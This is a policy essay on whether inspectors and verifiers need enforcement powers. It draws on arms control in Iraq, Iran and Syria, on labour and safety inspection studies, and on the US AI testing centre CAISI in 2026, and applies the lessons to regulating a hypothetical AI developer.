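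Embedded evaluators would still need somewhere to send their findings. Under a divided system, they could report straight to the regulator without first asking Larkfield or their own employer. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO reports to the company and the government at the same time would help, because an evaluator who works beside Larkfield's engineers every day will often be tempted to give them another week to fix a problem before reporting it.

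### Certifying countries

An international body could divide the work in a similar way by checking national regulators and leaving them to oversee companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new organisation of this kind, which would set minimum standards and certify whether each country's regulation met them. Countries would then refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips.

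The organisation would have to check that the national regulator tested models and acted on the results, because a country could pass an excellent law and ignore it. It would not need inspectors in Larkfield's offices or any power to impose penalties. Each importing country could act by itself, so the consequences would not depend on a vote like the one in the UN Security Council, to which the nuclear agency refers violations.

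Trager and colleagues used aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments supervise their airlines. In 2015 it found serious failings in Thailand's system for certifying airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand had to re-examine its airlines, and the organisation lifted its warning in 2017 without having had to fine anyone.

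AI would be harder than aviation to control through trade. Officials can see which country an airliner comes from when it lands, but they couldn't tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether its designers had used an uncertified model. The countries with the leading developers are also the hardest to exclude. Thailand needed access to foreign airports, but in AI much of the world's business already depends on the United States. If the organisation refused to certify American AI, many governments would probably look for a reason not to act. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous work into a military programme.

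### Cambodia's garment factories

The United States and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, divided the tasks this way in Cambodia. At the time, rich countries limited clothing imports through quotas, and a bigger quota meant more sales and jobs. In January 1999 the United States and Cambodia agreed that Cambodia's quota could grow by up to an extra 14% a year if its factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. They later raised the maximum to 18%.

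At first nobody could reliably tell the American government whether the factories complied. Cambodia's own labour inspectors were poorly paid and open to bribery, and unions and factory owners gave conflicting accounts. In December 1999 the United States refused the full increase. It granted a smaller one after Cambodia agreed to let the ILO inspect the factories. Inspecting factories was new for the ILO, which normally dealt with governments.

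The inspections began in 2001. The ILO hired and trained Cambodian inspectors, who made unannounced visits with a checklist of several hundred questions and interviewed workers and managers separately. A factory first received its own results and had time to fix the problems. After a return visit, the ILO published a report that named the factory and listed the problems it had not fixed. The American government read these reports, consulted other sources such as unions, and decided on the quota without a recommendation from the ILO.

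One weakness of the scheme was that it rewarded the whole country, so a factory could cheat its workers and still benefit from a quota increase that others had earned. At first, a factory could also stay out of the inspections. The Cambodian government closed this second gap by giving export licences under the quota only to factories that took part. This added a third part to the system, which neither the ILO nor the United States could have supplied alone.

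*Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2006), by a former State Department labour official, describes the results. Inspectors initially found no forced labour and little child labour, but many factories underpaid their workers or made them work illegal amounts of overtime. On return visits, inspectors found that factories were paying wages more accurately and had corrected many safety problems. Excessive overtime was much harder to reduce. Garment jobs rose from roughly 80,000 in 1998 to about 270,000 in 2004, so better conditions evidently did not drive the industry away.

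It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the quotas caused. Almost every exporting factory had to take part, so there was no similar group of uninspected factories to compare them with, and some foreign buyers were making their own demands. The system also did little about violence against unions. In January 2004 a gunman killed Chea Vichea, the leader of one of Cambodia's largest unions.

When the worldwide quota system ended on 1 January 2005, the United States lost its means of rewarding Cambodia. Exports and jobs kept growing until the recession of 2008 and 2009, although many people had expected the factories to move to China. The growth continued partly because the United States and Europe placed temporary limits on Chinese clothing. The ILO continued its inspections under the name Better Factories Cambodia, and the Cambodian government kept participation compulsory for exporters.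 Clothing brands that feared a scandal now supplied much of the pressure, by buying the inspection reports and threatening to take their orders elsewhere.

In 2006 the ILO also stopped naming factories that failed to correct problems. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that factories without a reputation-conscious buyer then improved more slowly, but kept the improvements they had already made. The end of the quotas less than two years earlier may explain some of the slowdown. In 2013 Stanford's human rights clinic and the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, published *Monitoring in the Dark*, which criticised the programme for keeping most of its findings from the workers they concerned. The ILO began naming factories again in 2014. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2020) found that compliance then rose, even though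 there were no longer quotas to reward it.

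## Do wider powers cost inspectors access and trust? Evidence from arms control

Critics of wide mandates expect inspectors who also destroy weapons, name culprits or trigger sanctions to lose access, and then the trust of the governments that read their findings. If they are right, the effect should show up in arms control, because a government with a secret weapons programme would rather keep inspectors out, whereas Cambodian factories let them in because they needed export licences. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have each had some of these wider powers.

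### Disarming Iraq

The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 as part of the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM could inspect any site it chose, and it had to destroy the banned weapons it found or supervise their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could not punish Iraq, but the Council would not lift its embargo on Iraqi oil until it was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed, so every report that disarmament was incomplete helped to prolong the sanctions.

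By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of chemicals for making it. Import records led to one of its biggest discoveries. Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected that August. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main biological weapons plant.

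Iraq seldom resisted the destruction itself. It refused to destroy some missile-making equipment in early 1992, but soon gave way. For the next two years, Iraqi workers and UN staff destroyed chemical agents together at Muthanna. The worst confrontations were over documents, ministries, security headquarters and presidential palaces. The government had much less to lose from the destruction of a shell it had already admitted to owning than from a search of the offices where it kept its secrets. On this evidence, UNSCOM's operational role did little harm to its access.

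The way UNSCOM searched for hidden weapons did more harm. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites, and most of its experts were on loan from governments that still paid them. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Israel helped interpret the pictures. To learn how Iraq moved things before an inspection, UNSCOM teams began intercepting the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, which also protected Saddam Hussein. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden its own eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had complained about American spies for years, and it seems to have been at least partly right.

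By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, then backed down in November under threat of attack. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. Butler withdrew the staff, and American and British forces began four days of bombing, with targets that included units that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years.

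Iraq might also have shut out an inspectorate with a cleaner record. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons and kept few records, so it could not prove that they were gone. It also had less and less to gain from cooperating. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If cooperating would not end the sanctions, no choice of mandate for the inspectors would have given Iraq a reason to cooperate.

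### The same powers with different staff

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC kept the right to go anywhere and the job of destroying forbidden weapons. Its inspectors, however, were UN employees, who may not take instructions from their own governments, and the UN paid them from Iraqi oil money it held. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence services but would not give them information in return.

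Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when American and British troops were gathering in the region. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Iraq usually gave them access at once, even to presidential sites. They also found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles before the UN withdrew its staff in March 2003. UNMOVIC therefore had the same operational role as UNSCOM, but much better access than UNSCOM had in its last years. The threat of invasion probably explains more of this improvement than the new staffing rules do.

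Later evidence largely supported UNMOVIC's findings. It reported a few empty chemical warheads and the missiles, but no stockpiles. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. American troops found thousands of chemical shells, but these dated from before 1991.

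None of this prevented the war. Blix had told the Council that Iraq could not account for some of its anthrax and nerve agent, but had warned against assuming that the missing material still existed. American and British leaders treated the gap as evidence of weapons. UNMOVIC had secured its independence as well as any inspectorate has, but it still lacked credibility with the two governments that mattered most.

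### Iran and the blame for other people's bombs

The IAEA has never destroyed a country's weapons against its will, and its own penalties go little further than withdrawing technical aid and suspending a member's privileges. Its staff take measurements and report their findings. Its 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a government has kept its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The Board refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

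On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. According to IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared, and Iran had not explained them credibly. The agency had concluded that three of these places belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. In its resolution, the Board said that inspectors could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, a much weaker claim than saying that it had. The Board put off referring Iran to the UN Security Council. The resolution passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, and Iran reportedly responded with plans for a new enrichment plant, according to UN Geneva (2025).

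Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026), and Iran suspended cooperation. On 9 September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November, inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites (Qazinform, *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*). The Board then passed another resolution asking for information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

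A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September Grossi said that inspectors' only work on the ground in Iran in more than six months had been one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June (Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026)). The agency could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by its own measure would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

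The Board made the referral on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the original finding. The agency's statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but the Board had put this off three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). They also dispute whether those sanctions, which Britain, France and Germany had moved to restore in 2025, are still in force. When Grossi came to brief the Council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

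The same procedure produced a very different result in 2006. After the Board reported Iran that year, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board had much the same powers in both years, but Russia and China were no longer willing to pressure Iran in 2026, as they had been in 2006.

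Compliance findings reduced the agency's access somewhat. Iran stopped voluntarily applying the agency's stricter inspection rules after the 2006 referral, and it gave up the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 resolution. Tabnak's *گروسی* reports Grossi's complaint that Iran usually reduces cooperation when the Board passes a resolution. But the bombing reduced access far more, driving out every inspector within weeks. The 2026 referral had little visible effect, partly because so little access remained. Inspectors were working at Bushehr again in October, and Iran was helping them bring in equipment for checking spent fuel.

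Bomb damage does not fully explain the lost access either. Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was also withholding information and access at sites nobody had attacked. Iran gives several reasons. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that its enemies attack the sites, disrupt verification and "then use that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution (quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*). In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran also argues that wartime inspections would help its enemies choose targets, and accuses Grossi of passing them sensitive information (Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). That newsletter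 offers no evidence for the accusation.

So a body that cannot enforce anything can still be blamed when others use force. The timing of the June 2025 finding made this almost inevitable, although reports of a coming Israeli attack were already circulating before the Board voted. Grossi says that the agency's report before the war was not fundamentally different from earlier ones, and that it is wrong to blame the agency for something it had nothing to do with. This is a fair defence of the inspectors' motives, but a government that expects to be bombed cares about who can use the report. Blix's rule against trading intelligence solves part of the problem, but it cannot stop a government from reading a public finding and ordering an air strike.

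The rest of the world still accepts the agency's work. The Board's three main resolutions passed with 19, 21 and 23 votes, each with three against, though some of the Board's members changed between votes. Russia and China said the referral lacked a legal basis and politicised a technical matter, so they were objecting to how the Board used the measurements. In the previous year, inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field and drawn conclusions about 179 states. Iran is the main exception, but two nuclear powers have also bombed it.

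### Naming the culprit in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, normally requires each country to destroy its own chemical weapons while OPCW inspectors check the work. Syria joined the convention to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta in August 2013 killed more than 1,400 people, by one widely used count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Syria was in the middle of a civil war and needed more help than usual, so the OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission to remove the chemicals from the country.

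The OPCW took on an unusually large operational role in removing and destroying Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria and its main ally, Russia, accepted it. Russia had helped to negotiate the plan, and the Security Council had endorsed it unanimously. Syrian forces moved the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in four countries destroyed most of the rest. The last shipment left Latakia on 23 June 2014, more than four months late.

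The joint mission could remove only what it knew about. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has reason to believe there were about 100 more (AP, 2026). The operation destroyed a large stockpile but left behind a smaller, secret one. Its success in destroying the declared stockpile may even have made Syria's declaration look more complete than it was.

Meanwhile, reports of chlorine attacks continued. In April 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission that could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The mission repeatedly found that they had been used. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify those responsible. By October 2017 the mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

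Russia agreed to renew the mechanism in November 2016, even though the mechanism had already blamed Syria for three chlorine attacks. The fourth finding against Syria concerned an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which Syria had supposedly given up. The United States had responded to that attack with cruise missiles. Russia vetoed a renewal two days before the report containing this finding appeared and vetoed two more in November 2017, which ended the mechanism.

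In June 2018 a special conference of OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was behind chemical attacks. Britain, where a Soviet-designed nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury three months earlier, had led the campaign for the change. Russia argued that only the UN Security Council could give the OPCW this power. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. It blamed Islamic State for another.

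Syria refused to deal with the team or let it into the country, so the investigators had to rely on samples and evidence gathered by others, interviews with witnesses abroad, satellite pictures and the remains of munitions. Attribution therefore clearly reduced access, but mostly for the team that did the attributing. OPCW staff checking the Syrian declaration continued to visit until early 2021, when a dispute over a visa for one of their experts halted the talks. By then they had been getting incomplete answers for almost seven years, starting long before the vote.

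A narrow mandate did not make the fact-finders trusted either. The most bitter dispute about the OPCW's honesty was over the Fact-Finding Mission's 2019 report on Douma, which found that chlorine had probably been used. Leaked documents showed that some inspectors disagreed with the conclusion. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW criticised two former inspectors for breaching confidentiality, while Russia and Syria cited their dissent as proof that the report was false. The report named no culprit, but it still implicated one side, because the rebels had no aircraft and anyone who accepted that cylinders of chlorine had fallen from the air could guess who had dropped them.

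Agreement among OPCW members has declined. Review conferences in 2003, 2008 and 2013 ended with agreed reports, but those of 2018 and 2023 did not. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. However, the decline started before members voted in 2018 to give the organisation the power of attribution. In November 2016 the Executive Council split by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions, over condemning Syria. The 2018 vote probably made the split worse, but no country has left the convention because of it.

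### A new government in Damascus

Rebels overthrew Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then gained much greater access, although its powers had not changed. A year later its staff had made eight trips to 23 sites, and Syria's delegate told the Security Council that they had unrestricted access (UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including a type of aerial bomb that particularly interested them because of past attacks. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) also reports that the Syrian authorities had arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme.

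In August the OPCW verified that the Syrian authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November its inspectors found what was probably production or weapons equipment. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and arranged interviews with witnesses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Grossi told the IAEA's general conference in September that the new government's cooperation had also allowed the agency to settle its questions about the Assad government's nuclear work.

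If the 2018 power had been the main reason for Syria's resistance, access should not have improved so much while the OPCW still had that power. The comparison is imperfect, because the new government is happy for inspectors to blame the old one and might be less welcoming if they accused its own soldiers. But this also suggests that a government judges a mandate largely by whom the inspectors are likely to accuse.

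Russia's changing position supports the same conclusion. It blocked attribution in Syria when the findings hurt an ally. But in September 2026 Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company, complained to the IAEA about attacks on nuclear plants that Russia attributes to Ukraine, and said the agency should name those responsible instead of merely recording the attacks. Eslami's demand that the IAEA condemn the strikes on Iran would widen the agency's mandate too. None of these governments has a settled view on whether inspectors should assign blame.

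### Narrow mandates in a quarrel between great powers

Political conflict can end inspections even when inspectors have no wider powers, which suggests that such powers are not the main problem. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Each country inspected the other's bases, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, so neither country could be outvoted. The treaty had no independent inspectorate and gave no one the power to punish. Russia still stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The treaty expired in February 2026.

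The UN's sanctions panels, another example, gather and publish evidence but cannot impose measures on anyone. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in March 2024, after 14 years of monitoring, and the panel on Iran followed in 2026. An American diplomat accused Russia and China of blocking panels whose reports might implicate them or their partners. If that is right, a body that only reports can be shut down because of what it reports.

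Great-power conflict can therefore destroy a narrow mandate as well as a wide one. It also explains the difference between the referrals of 2006 and 2026 better than the IAEA's design does. Wider powers also have an effect, though a smaller one, as in Syria's refusal to admit the attribution team and Iran's reactions to Board resolutions. The power to destroy weapons seems to reduce access and trust the least. Iraq, Syria under Assad and Syria under its new government all accepted inspectors who supervised destruction, although Iraq and Assad did so under threat of attack.

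Links to national intelligence services may damage trust more than any formal power does. Iraq had made false complaints about UNSCOM, and UNSCOM's links to these services gave it a true one to use instead. Inspectors still need tips from intelligence services, but an inspectorate can employ its own staff, decline to give anything in return and check each tip itself. In March 2003, for example, the IAEA checked documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and found that they were forged.

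### What carries over to AI

AI verifiers are likely to face UNSCOM's staffing problem soon. Suppose a Chinese developer gives an American institute a copy of a model without its safeguards. The institute would learn the model's weaknesses, and under the American scheme for testing new models, an electronic spy agency is in charge of the classified benchmarks. The developer would reasonably fear that the weaknesses would be used to attack its customers. An international verifier could adopt Blix's rules by employing its own staff and banning them from passing test results to intelligence services. Specialists on loan from AI companies would create the same problem, because a company could learn a competitor's secrets through them.

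Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency compares what a government declares with what inspectors measure and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with both. An AI verifier could compare a company's list of chips with what inspectors find at the data centre and with the manufacturer's sales records.

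Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments as the easiest tool to copy, because nobody has to consent to it. Voluntary reports by developers come next. Krawec gives a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to a uranium account, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. So most of the tools that can be built today are ones a dishonest developer could evade.

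A government can also start with a modest system and strengthen it. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors, for example, checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends an early, incomplete system for AI with legal authority to close its gaps quickly. The OPCW's history suggests deciding at the start how members can later add a power such as attribution. OPCW members added that power during a dispute about Syria, so Russia could present a general rule as one aimed at Syria.

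Inspectors can count uranium and chips, but a trained model is a file that can be deleted. Inspectors in Iran found particles from a programme that had ended many years earlier, and Iraq's old shells were still in the ground two decades after it buried or lost them. If Larkfield secretly trained a model and deleted it the day before an inspection, the inspector might find only logs and records of heavy electricity use. AI inspectors shut out for a few months could therefore lose evidence of a kind that nuclear inspectors could still collect.

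The same difference makes destruction less useful. UNSCOM could watch a missile being crushed and know that Iraq had one fewer, but a verifier that watched Larkfield delete Wren could not rule out another copy. Removing chips from a data centre would be much more like removing sarin from Syria, because chips are physical objects that are hard to replace. As in Syria, the owner might have left some off the list.

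## Does verification change behaviour when the verifier cannot punish?

Inspectors can have full access and everybody's trust and still not change anyone's behaviour. Arms control gives researchers few chances to measure the effect of inspections, because there are only a handful of cases and a war or a change of government usually makes that effect hard to isolate. Workplace safety is much easier to study. American inspectors made almost 97,000 visits in 2006 alone, and researchers can use insurance claims to compare injuries after visits that ended in a fine with injuries after visits that didn't.

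### Factory inspections with and without fines

The main American workplace safety regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets rules for employers and fines those who break them. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied how its inspections affected injuries at single-site manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania with more than ten employees between 1998 and 2005. They used insurance claims and employment records to work out how often injuries kept people off work. After an inspection that led to a penalty, injuries fell by an average of 19–24% a year for two years. Inspections without a penalty had no such effect, and neither did inspections at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

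*Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (Gray and Scholz, 1991) had found the same pattern in 6,842 factories between 1979 and 1985, where the whole improvement came from inspections that imposed penalties. But *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2004) estimated that the reduction in injuries from an inspection with a penalty fell from about 15% in the earliest years studied to 8% in 1987–91 and a negligible 1% in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff tested several explanations for the decline but could not settle on one.

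Comparing inspections that led to fines with those that didn't cannot show whether a verifier needs the power to punish, because inspectors do not hand out fines at random. Suppose ten factories have unguarded saws and ten others have none. Inspectors fine the first ten, which then fit guards. Injuries fall only there, because the other owners had nothing to fix. The comparison would make the fines look effective, although a letter with no penalty might have had the same result. The inspectors actually studied also all worked for an agency that could fine, so none of them was in the position of CAISI, the American AI testing centre, which cannot.

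Advisory visits, in which a consultant points out hazards in a factory but does not fine anybody, are a closer match. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and that advisory visits mostly do not. The Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research organisation where Tompa works, says more cautiously that the review found no evidence that advice helped. Tompa thought that more thorough advice than these studies covered might still help. The review also found that a first inspection improves compliance much more than later ones, and that the possibility of an inspection has less effect than an actual penalty.

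Other reviewers are less sure. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term. It called the effect of fines uncertain and rated the evidence low to very low quality. The case for penalties is therefore decent but not overwhelming.

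It is also odd that the fines worked. They averaged about $500 to $600, and a researcher quoted in *The evidence is in* found the effect surprisingly strong for penalties that small. By the earlier calculation of Larkfield's expected fine, a sum like that should deter hardly anybody. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, offer a plausible explanation. Injuries fell even when they were unrelated to the violations that inspectors cited, which suggests that the inspection made managers pay more attention to safety in general.

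If that is right, a small fine works mainly because a manager has to deal with it. A verifier without sanctions might get a similar effect from a finding alarming enough to reach senior people. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day, though it faced no fine. A costly repair would be a harder test. The Pennsylvania study also found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and every leading AI company is far larger than that.

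### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so the inspection may not have caused the drop. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, describes a study with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson that avoids most of this problem. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The study paired 409 of these firms, all with a single site, with similar uninspected firms in the same industry and region.

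They counted insurance claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so a firm can seem to become more dangerous after an inspection when it has only started recording more injuries. An AI verifier could face the same problem. If Larkfield reports twice as many incidents after an audit, it may have become more careless, or it may be reporting incidents it used to leave out.

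The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. Levine and his colleagues found no detectable harm to employment, sales or credit ratings. Slightly fewer of the inspected firms had closed by 2006 (4.4% against 5.6%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate because the researchers had to build the comparison group by matching. They did not know which firms had been eligible for the random draw but not selected. Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial therefore slightly overstates its strength. The firms were also small and unusually dangerous, and the researchers could not measure whether the risk of an inspection made other firms more careful.

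The bigger limitation for judging a verifier without powers is that California's inspectors could issue fines. The study did not compare visits that ended in a penalty with visits that did not. It is good evidence that inspection backed by law makes workplaces safer at little cost to employers, but it does not show how much inspectors would achieve without that backing.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled European and North American studies, which also involved government inspectors, and estimated that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces than at others. The margin of error is wide, from 3% to 43%.

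### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which can order a factory to close. The regulator doubled its rate of inspection at a group of plants chosen at random, so it could not direct the extra visits to plants it suspected. Compliance improved only slightly. If inspections themselves were the main reason plants complied, doubling them should have improved compliance a good deal.

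Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters. Suppose 5% of plants pollute so badly that the regulator would act against them. Sixty random visits would reach three of these plants on average, and the other 57 visits would produce at most a warning letter. If inspectors instead followed their suspicions and were right 15% of the time, sixty visits would reach nine.

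Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about how much each plant emitted. Better monitoring would have reduced pollution further, but the experiment suggests that extra checks achieve little if they seldom find anything that someone will act on.

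A voluntary AI testing scheme has a version of this problem. The Gujarat regulator could at least inspect the plant it distrusted most. A voluntary verifier tests the models that developers bring to it, when it suits them. It can direct its staff towards certain dangers, but it can't search for a model that Larkfield has chosen not to disclose.

### CAISI in 2026

At the start of 2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which extended its testing arrangements to most of the leading American developers. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) links the government's new interest in testing to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software had alarmed security officials in April. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned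 checks to the approval of new drugs.

The centre's position inside the government was much weaker than this suggests. In April it had hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its head. The White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Later in May the Commerce Department took the section about the three new agreements off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

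Chris Fall, who followed Burns, resigned after a few months. The director of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been its acting head since then. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* mentions other departures. Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

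Testing continued. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, which it had developed with the centre and tried on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered a question even when they had recognised that it might be dangerous. This finding is useful, but it came through a private partner and was about models in general. Customers could no longer get the government's opinion of a particular new model.

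### The June decisions

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government later approved a wider release.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, has some of the best technical staff in Washington and seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the withdrawal. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do. Yet Transformer describes CAISI's part in both decisions as peripheral. On its account, the order against Anthropic came out of a struggle between people with influence over the President, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary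 Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access.

The United States did have enforcement in June, and it was quick and severe. It took two leading models off the market, which few AI regulators anywhere could have done. But CAISI's results had no legal connection to the people with this power, who could act without a bad result from CAISI and could have ignored one.

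That damages the incentive to be safe, even if every individual decision happens to be right. Suppose Larkfield has a 30% chance of losing Wren whether its tests go well or badly. Larkfield gains nothing by passing them and would do better to spend the money on lobbyists. A penalty changes behaviour only if it falls more often on those who break the rule than on those who keep it, and a separate enforcer can only tell them apart by using somebody's tests.

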